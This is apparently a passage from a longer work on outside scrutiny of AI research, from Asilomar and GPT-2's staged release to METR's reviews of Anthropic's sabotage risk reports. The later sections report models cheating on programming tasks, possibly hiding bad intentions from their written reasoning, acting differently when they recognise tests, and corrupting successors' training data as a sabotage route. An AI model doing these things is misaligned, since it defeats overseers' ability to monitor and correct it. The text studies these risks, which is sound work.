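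The historian Benjamin Hurlbut instead criticizes the scientists at Asilomar for treating the problem as one of laboratory safety, which made it something they could solve themselves. He argues that they left out ecologists and other experts, the public, and the broader question of whether the technology was a good idea. Shevlane applies this criticism to AI in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*.

In February 2009, a panel of AI researchers also met at Asilomar to discuss the field's long-term future. Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, had convened it in 2008. The panel could recommend research but not restrict it. Most members doubted that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human control, though they wanted more work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. The panel led to no rules. Its clearest result is the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence,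 a series of expert reports that Horvitz and Stanford University started in 2014 to continue its work.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar, with participants from universities, companies and other organisations. The meeting produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants who responded. One principle called on developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another called for strict controls on AI that improves itself, but did not specify the controls or who should check them. Thousands of researchers signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018 without making them binding. Companies have since competed intensely, with little sign that the principles slowed them down.

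The AI meetings had no funder like NIH. Companies that train frontier models use their own or their investors' money, so a public agency cannot stop them by withdrawing a grant. A government could get similar power by requiring licences or controlling access to chips, but a meeting of scientists could not. Software is also much easier to copy than a biology laboratory, which became a problem for OpenAI in 2019.

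### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), but released only a version with 117 million. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as fake news and spam. It also called the decision an experiment, because AI researchers would eventually need rules about what to publish.

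OpenAI's own staff decided what to release. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 people in AI research, quotes a pseudonymous senior member of OpenAI who called the decision partly symbolic. This person said the field would not be ready for more dangerous models unless it started to change its habits with GPT-2. From May, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and let selected outside researchers study the unreleased ones. These partners could report their findings but could not delay a release.

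| 2019 | OpenAI's release | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million parameters | |
| May | 345 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, and held back the largest version |
| June | | A student in Germany announced a copy of GPT-2, then decided not to release it |
| August | 774 million | Two students at Brown University released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy |
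| September | | The software company Salesforce released a 1.6-billion-parameter model, and the Grover team released its largest version |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

OpenAI could withhold its model but could not stop others from building one. Connor Leahy, a German student, built a copy using about $43,000 worth of computing that Google provided free. OpenAI's staff explained the possible misuses to Leahy, who still leaned towards releasing it. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, then argued that this model would do little harm but that a habit of caution would matter later. That persuaded Leahy not to release the copy, which turned out to be much worse than the original.

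The Brown students released their copy on 22 August, two days after OpenAI reported that nobody had yet published a model of that size. Their release meant that Leahy's restraint no longer mattered, an example of the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI had also made copying more attractive by restricting access, since both the Brown students and the Grover team wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own models after failing to get the access they needed. Google had a commercial reason to help, because papers on large models advertised its chips.

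Companies were more cooperative. The AI company Hugging Face held back its larger model until OpenAI released its own. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, although it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news. Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" that kept comparable models from malicious users for about four to seven months.

The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI at the time for hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI's final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), concluded that staged release and research partnerships were worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Anyone could have downloaded an equivalent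 model since August, which favours the second explanation, though less than three months is a short time in which to observe misuse.

The outside researchers had some influence. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of GPT-2. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the medium version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more willing to release the full model. But the senior staff member told Shevlane that the availability of similar models had contributed too, so it is unclear whether a more worrying result from Cornell would have changed the decision.

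### Rules for publication and internal review boards

Soon after the first GPT-2 release, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from companies, universities and civil society, held a dinner for researchers and managers. The guests disagreed about whether companies should check papers for possible malicious uses before publication. One guest, who had recently designed the review process at a major company, left wanting to look into adding such a check. Shevlane does not report whether the company added one.

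Two years later, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its purpose, possible consequences and computing needs, and should discuss harms more openly. Research leaders should review possible harms earlier and praise staff who identify them. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and send risky papers through a separate review. The partnership could not enforce these recommendations. NeurIPS had announced its impact statements and its checklist before the recommendations appeared, so the recommendations did not cause either.

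Publication rules from other fields are hard to copy. A computer-security researcher who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft and wait for a repair before publishing. A researcher who finds a way to make realistic fake videos has nobody comparable to tell because, as the Partnership on AI points out, the weakness is in human eyesight. The partnership suggested that organisations could review their own research before publication, with a fast route for low-risk work. This would resemble the institutional review boards that approve studies on human subjects, though those boards normally act before a study begins. The partnership also warned that a company might claim to be acting responsibly when it was really protecting its intellectual property.

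*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, proposed a Catastrophic Risk Review Board inside each company, made up of members of its safety and security teams. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about extreme risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. They could store sensitive findings in a private, date-stamped archive, which might let them prove later that they made a discovery first. This would ease one of the Partnership on AI's worries, that cautious researchers lose credit for their work.

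An obvious weakness of the proposed board is that its members work for the company whose papers and models they review. NIH's rules require at least two members of a local biosafety committee to come from outside the institution. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) suggested using independent expert panels to review AI papers and keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky. Outsiders could use such a record to check whether a board had ever rejected a paper.

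### What companies let their staff publish

Frontier AI companies review their employees' papers before publication for at least three reasons: a paper might embarrass the company, help a competitor or help someone cause harm. When a paper doesn't appear, outsiders usually can't tell why.

Some decisions to withhold research were clearly about danger. Facebook did not release the code for Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods for attacking some widely used cryptography. Other decisions are harder to classify. In a 2023 statement cited by Wasil and colleagues, Anthropic said it rarely publishes research on AI capabilities because it does not want to speed up AI progress, but this policy also keeps useful methods from its rivals.

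Some of the evidence about reputation comes from a former OpenAI employee who spoke to Transformer anonymously for fear of professional retaliation. The employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not scientific quality. The employee also said people avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. One person's account can't show how common this was, and employees who leave may be unusually critical. But if the account is accurate, company review influences which research people begin.

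A public dispute at Google raised similar suspicions in 2020. Internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected the company wanted to suppress criticism of a technology it was developing. Gebru left the company over the dispute, in what Google called a resignation and Gebru called a dismissal. A conference accepted the paper and published it in 2021.

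Competition has become a more open reason for delaying publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, largely from unnamed current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. A fixed delay suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, but it makes less sense as protection against misuse unless somebody uses the time to prepare a defence.

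The best test of a company's motives for restricting publication is research that would embarrass the company without helping an attacker, such as a finding that a product treats some users unfairly or that a safety test gives misleading results. A company that reviews papers only for danger would let its staff publish such work promptly. It could show this by recording the reason for each refusal and letting an outside reviewer read the records in confidence.

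### How far these cases generalise

People remember the ALPAC and Lighthill reports and the 1975 Asilomar meeting because important events followed them. Many other committees have reported on research with no effect, and few people study those. The famous cases therefore can't show how often outside review works.

One case, the biologists' pause, is still enough to disprove the claim that scientists will never voluntarily stop exciting work. The companies that followed OpenAI's schedule show that competitors can sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. These cases can't establish that today's companies would hold back models worth billions of dollars. GPT-2 was a research project with no large market, so OpenAI lost little by waiting nine months to release it.

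The effects of a review are the hardest thing to establish, because funders and companies choose when to ask for one and whom to ask. A historian could get closer by comparing fields that a funder sent for review with fields that it doubted just as much but did not send. Nobody outside the companies has the records needed to make a similar comparison of their decisions.

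## Claims of AI progress checked by other disciplines

Outsiders can judge a mathematical proof more easily than a company's reasons for withholding a paper, because the proof contains all the evidence. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists could therefore check some of the most striking evidence of AI progress without the companies' help.

On 5 October two academics published faster algorithms for two classic problems, based on a discovery by an Anthropic model. The next day OpenAI published 372 results from an unreleased model, many of them solutions to famous open problems. Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, wrote on 7 October that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. In November OpenAI and Anthropic both proved a conjecture from 1979.

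### What a proof assistant checks

An author using Lean writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in very small steps. Lean's core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the proof.

The 1979 conjecture, by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each is a sum of more than six billion products. A shortcut finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions, but nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an m × m permanent grows faster than any fixed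 power of m, which would rule out such a shortcut. Specialists write the conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

Anthropic's proof of the VP ≠ VNP hypothesis fills a 70-page paper, with a Lean version of about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company's notes on the release: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." The individual steps did not need a human check because Lean verifies them. A bug in Lean could in principle let a mistake through, but three independently written checkers accepted the proof, Root.cz reports in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

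People still have to check that the formal theorem means what the paper's title promises. Suppose the Lean file stated only that the permanent needs more than m³ operations for large m, rather than more than any fixed power of m. Lean would still accept a correct proof, even though the theorem would be much weaker. A specialist can look for such slips by reading only the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, not all 73,000 lines. OpenAI made this check easier by publishing its own proof and Lean version about six hours after Anthropic, because two teams that translated the conjecture separately are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The two proofs take different approaches, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

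Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found existing solutions on the web, as Marcus recounts in *Erdosgate*. Knowing the literature was enough to spot the error, and mathematicians and AI researchers objected within hours. Bubeck deleted the post the next day.

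Judging a theorem's importance also takes a specialist. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the new theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in a November post, *VP ≠ VNP*. According to RBC-Ukraine, Tom Gur of Cambridge University called the progress unprecedented. Researchers still need time to study the proofs and find out where else the methods apply.

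Specialists' expectations have changed quickly. In June, Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that a "huge chasm" separated the Erdős problems AI was solving from the Millennium problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He did not expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP, one of the Millennium problems, in his lifetime. Less than six months later, AI had proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz.

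### From a correct proof to an understood one

Only some of OpenAI's 372 results came with Lean versions. OpenAI has retracted one of the 372, which reported partial progress on the Hodge conjecture, because of a sign error. Lean would have rejected a proof with such an error.

A proof can pass Lean and still be of little use to other researchers at first. One of the results with a Lean version is the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems can't feasibly be approximated even slightly better than current methods allow. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and the claims she needed were scattered. She spent several weeks on it with other specialists, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture, and with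 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had given two talks that explained the main innovation as a new kind of code and identified two ingredients that other researchers might use.

In October OpenAI also published a faster way to multiply large matrices. The school method takes about n³ operations for two n × n matrices, and decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's method lowers it to 2.25. Outside researchers have since proved again that the method works, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Proving a result again takes far more effort than running a checker, but the people who do it learn to explain and adapt the method. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and formalized the exponent in Lean. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible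 exponent to be 2. The theorem is about the number of arithmetic operations for very large matrices, so engineers can't use it to predict how fast a program will run on a particular chip.

Anthropic's October discovery concerned two problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of n points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement would save about 1% of the steps, before counting the new method's overheads.

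Only a specialist would know why such a small saving matters. For decades researchers had assumed that nobody could improve on the exponents of 2 for 3SUM and 3 for shortest routes. They had also shown that a fast algorithm for any of many other problems would give a fast one for 3SUM or shortest routes, and concluded that those other problems must be hard too. That argument no longer holds, because the assumption was wrong. Some of the same connections between problems also give faster algorithms for other tasks, such as comparing the structures of RNA molecules.

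Claude found the algorithm, and Anthropic paid Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT to write it up. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams explained that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened Claude's proof. They take full responsibility for the paper, though Claude also checked its main results in Lean. They had earlier tried similar ideas without success, so they could see what Claude had done differently. It had used a less obvious algebraic identity, due to Arnold Schönhage, that lets the algorithm skip work on unneeded parts of a matrix product.

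Nine days later Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, gave a simpler argument with weaker exponents, also with AI help. It rests on a case of Schönhage's identity that anyone can check with school algebra. If p₃ = 0 and q₁ + q₂ + q₃ = 0, then

Σ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃) = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

where the sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. The right side is part of one entry in a matrix product and takes two multiplications. The left side takes seven, which looks worse. But the x's and y's can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the six products in the sum also serves at least 80 other entries. If every entry is wanted, the cost falls from 2 multiplications per entry to about 1.07.

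Aaronson sees drawbacks in both companies' approaches. OpenAI set off a race to explain messy proofs, work that may bring little credit. Anthropic chose which mathematicians would present its model's work, which gave readers a paper they could follow on the first day. But it also meant that the company was paying the first experts who explained why the result matters, and checking the proof in Lean can't correct for any bias in their explanation.

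None of these checks shows how often a model succeeds. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, with roughly three hours of computing for each, which gives a success rate of about 9%. Outsiders can verify the successes but have to rely on OpenAI for the number of failures.

### Cryptographic findings, published and withheld

Cryptographers also have an agreed test for a new attack, which is how much computing it needs compared with the best known attack. If the attack is public, they can apply the test quickly. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a researcher in Shanghai, published a quantum attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several new encryption schemes. Other researchers found a fatal mistake in its ninth step, as Schneier (2024) describes in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*. It took them eight days, according to TechTarget's *RSAC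 panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024).

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, an experimental scheme for digital signatures, and HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. Anthropic's report also included an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption standard. Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* says that Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, but that two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

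On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers on lattices. One describes a quantum algorithm that would beat earlier methods on very large versions of the problems behind two US encryption standards. Anthropic had shown the findings to several cryptographers two weeks earlier, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment on the day of the release. It found that at the sizes in use, the new method needs far more computing than older attacks, which are themselves impractical (summarised in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). One panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, as ITPro notes in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography,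 says NCSC*. He therefore has a reason to defend them, but the papers are public and anyone can redo the estimate.

The two weeks of private review gave the panel time to prepare, but before the release rumours spread that AI had broken the encryption in everyday use. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

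In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot check the findings. They added that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. The agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and it is not public whether British specialists checked the mathematics themselves.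 If they did not, the British confirmation adds little to the American one.

Other evidence suggests that the findings are serious. Two rival companies separately found weaknesses, and both are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. The move is expensive, and neither company would gain much by doing it for show. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

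Secrecy is reasonable here, since a weakness in the mathematics can't be fixed with a quick software update. But a company can sometimes demonstrate an attack without revealing it. An outside cryptographer could create new keys and publish only the public half of each, and the company could then return the secret halves. This works only if the attack is practical to run, and these attacks may need too much computation. In that case, members of the review group could read the work in confidence and publish their own estimate of the computation required.

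One of its members, Chris Peikert, wants companies to go further and give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models. He also wants them to publish failed attacks, because a scheme that has survived a serious attempt deserves more trust, and at present only the companies know which schemes have.

### Measuring general intelligence

No one has an equivalent test for AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to build one from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, but vocabulary scores predict reaction times less well. So the theory treats knowledge and speed as separate broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

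Each of the test's ten abilities is worth up to 10 points. Hendrycks's team divided the points for each ability among narrower skills, tested the models on each skill and added up the scores.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
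| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The separate scores are more useful than the total. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that developers can partly hide by letting a model reread a long record of earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, because a system could score 90 overall and still be unable to store new long-term memories.

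Equal weights are simple, but nothing in the psychology requires them. If the first three abilities in the table counted double, GPT-5 would score 66%. If the three kinds of memory counted double, it would score 50%. Adding up the scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), objects that general intelligence requires competence in every area, and averages the ten scores in ways that penalise low ones more heavily. Multiplying them together, for instance, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its memory scores is zero. Fourati's measure combines a range of such averages and puts GPT-5 at about 24%. The dispute is only over how to combine the ten scores, so more testing would not resolve it.

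A deeper objection is that the ten abilities come from studies of people. A reasoning puzzle measures reasoning in someone who has never seen it, but the puzzle, or thousands like it, may have been in a model's training data. Hendrycks's team suggests rewording questions to detect this. Rewording doesn't help if a model's abilities are organised differently from a person's, and there is some evidence that they are. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined which scores rose and fell together across 29 language models and 27 tasks, and found three broad abilities: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Its tasks covered less ground than the ten-part test and its models are now old, so three is probably not the final number either.

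Researchers have since proposed other measures. In 2026 Google DeepMind published its own list of ten abilities, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own abilities). It proposed testing AI systems and a representative sample of adults on the same tasks, to show how the systems compare with people. That would be an improvement, though DeepMind would be helping to design the test for its own products. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects human ability as the standard and proposes assessing whether a system can learn to exceed people at any important task, which would require someone to decide which tasks are important.

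### Why some checks are decisive

Valiant stated the conjecture in 1979, long before any AI company had an interest in the answer, and specialists had agreed for decades on what would count as a proof. Lean then made the steps easy to check. By contrast, researchers are still choosing a test for AGI while companies release the systems it is supposed to measure, and each possible test favours some systems over others.

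The withheld cryptographic findings are more like the mathematical claims than claims of AGI, because cryptographers know what evidence they would need. A few of them with access to the work could probably settle the question within weeks. Psychologists with full access to a frontier model would produce better scores for each ability, but they would still disagree about how to combine the scores and whether the result measures general intelligence.

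Even a conclusive check of an AI model's results may have little effect on whether a company releases the model. When OpenAI published its 372 results, it had not yet released the model that produced them, and Aaronson expected the release decision to depend on the company's safety board. Mathematicians could confirm to the board that the proofs were correct, but this would not establish whether the model was safe.

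## Outside reviews of companies' written risk reports

Some companies write risk reports, which use evidence to argue how dangerous their models are and explain why the company thinks the models are safe enough. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's risk reports go further than the system cards it publishes with new models, because they estimate the overall risk and give the company's reasons for continuing. A risk report depends on facts that only the company knows, such as how it trained a model and how closely it monitors the model's behavior.

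METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what frontier models can do on their own and how dangerous that is. It has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk assessments. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it free access to their models.

### How METR reviews a report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how one such review worked. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a complete draft of the report and marked the passages it planned to remove before publication. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also read a draft review by an internal Anthropic team and could ask Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model, Claude Opus 4.

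METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on, asking the company to confirm or reject each one. Several concerned the model's written reasoning. Recent models work through hard problems in written steps, which people can read for signs of bad intentions. But if a developer penalises a model during training for writing down a bad intention, the model may keep the intention and learn to stop writing it down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. METR could not have checked this answer from the finished report alone, but when it asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

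To test Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had spoken to only one by the time it finished, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, and had to trust the company on points like these.

METR separately assessed the confidential passages that Anthropic had redacted. It considered whether Anthropic had good reasons for the redactions, whether the public lost much by them, and whether any missing passage affected METR's own disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and reasonable, since they mostly covered technical details that competitors could use. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the computing estimate with METR, but it did not publish the figure.

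Both sides then revised their documents. METR calls an objection "significant" if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain, and "critical" if it is likely to affect the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of METR's review had 6 significant and 17 minor objections. The published version has 3 significant and 9 minor objections, some of them new, and no critical ones. Anthropic checked the review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, and made no changes.

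### The pilot on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was written as practice for commitments the company had made about more capable models. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judge the risk of sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible. They define sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They consider nine ways this could happen, including a model corrupting its successors' training data or distorting decisions inside a government. They argue that Opus 4 was too unreliable for long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

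METR accepted the overall conclusion and the argument about reliability, but only mostly agreed with the other two arguments. A model may be able to make a simple decision, such as behaving well when a situation looks like a test, without writing out its reasoning. If so, innocent-looking reasoning and good test results are weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. METR also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage would be complex. If corrupting training data took only a few easy steps, a model's unreliability on long tasks would offer little protection.

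Anthropic had also cited exercises in which auditors found a fault that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR thought this fault was too common and too easy to trigger for the exercises to show whether auditors would find a subtle one. Testing peer reviewers by planting errors in papers has a similar problem, because the result depends on how obvious the errors are.

Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with the reviewers led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. The work also supported training changes meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. This is the best evidence from the three reviews that outside criticism affected how Anthropic builds models, although it is the company's own account and doesn't separate METR's influence from that of the internal reviewers. The review came too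 late to affect the release of Opus 4 or 4.1, which people were already using. Anthropic published the report without settling all its disagreements with the reviewers.

### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every later model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. In the report on Opus 4.6, it again described the risk as "very low but not negligible".

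METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) draws on the full report, which has five passages missing from the public version, as well as a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but had two major disagreements with the argument for it.

One criticism was that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and that Anthropic had not studied in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised them as artificial or whether it then behaved differently. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not tested the two models in quite the same way. Cheating on a programming task is very different from sabotage, but Anthropic's assessment had missed some of the misbehaviour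 that METR knew about, so it could have missed other kinds too. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, a subjective assessment of the kind the reports were supposed to make unnecessary. METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

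Anthropic's private answers resolved some of METR's objections. In one answer, Anthropic said that its experiment on whether a model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

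METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer advising on whether to release the model would not have had it.

The review has two versions because Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's draft review. METR assessed both the original report of 11 February and the revision of 3 March, and published the two assessments on 12 March. For the revised report, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections but kept its two major disagreements. One dropped objection was that Anthropic looked for the origin of bad goals almost entirely in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although earlier stages of training might also produce them. METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the original. Both versions list the dropped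 objections in an appendix, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic had addressed.

### The section on automated research

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the company's models as a whole. One section covers AI that automates research and development, especially research on AI itself. Anthropic fears that such automation could speed up progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or allow AI systems with dangerous goals to cause a catastrophe. It called the present risk "very low" because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate such research.

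Anthropic's automated tests no longer clearly showed that Opus 4.6 was less capable than an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one set of research tasks would rule out that level of ability, and the model scored 0.613. On another set, it had reached or nearly reached the highest score on most tasks. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. According to the report, none of them thought there was a better than 50% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improved tools.

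For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the survey questions, a summary of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, an internal review and some internal data on the pace of AI research. It found that the lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic could therefore have reported the same result even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low.

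Five of the 16 had also given a higher answer at first, with three thinking the replacement likely and two thinking it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, but did not single out anyone with a low answer for follow-up. It then reported that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. But one of them never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 out of 15, with one answer missing. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form. The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, because it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

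METR also found a gap in the argument, which is that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for example by doing all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. The employees' median estimate was that Opus 4.6 had already doubled their productivity. METR doubts such estimates because its own randomised trials have shown that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. However, this is also a reason to doubt the employees' forecasts about AI replacing a researcher.

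METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but its main criticism was that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in any important field.

This review also has two versions, but here METR wrote the second before it had seen a revised report. The original covers the section as it stood on 27 April. METR expected Anthropic to explain the missing answer and to add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements in tools, and the update allows for both corrections. They would make the description of the survey more accurate but would not improve the survey itself. METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and offer an answer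 such as "less than 1%".

METR published both versions on 8 May, about three months after the report's date. By then Anthropic had announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

Shortly before METR published this review, Anthropic made outside review a more formal part of its policy. Anthropic says that from 29 April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could request an outside review of a risk report and had to approve the reviewers. In August the company published another risk report, in which it wrote that its clearest tests no longer registered gains in ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the Trust had not requested an outside review.

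### METR's own report on four companies

In all three reviews, Anthropic chose the argument and METR criticised it. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR built its own argument about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used the models. The report was published on 19 May 2026 and covers February and March of that year.

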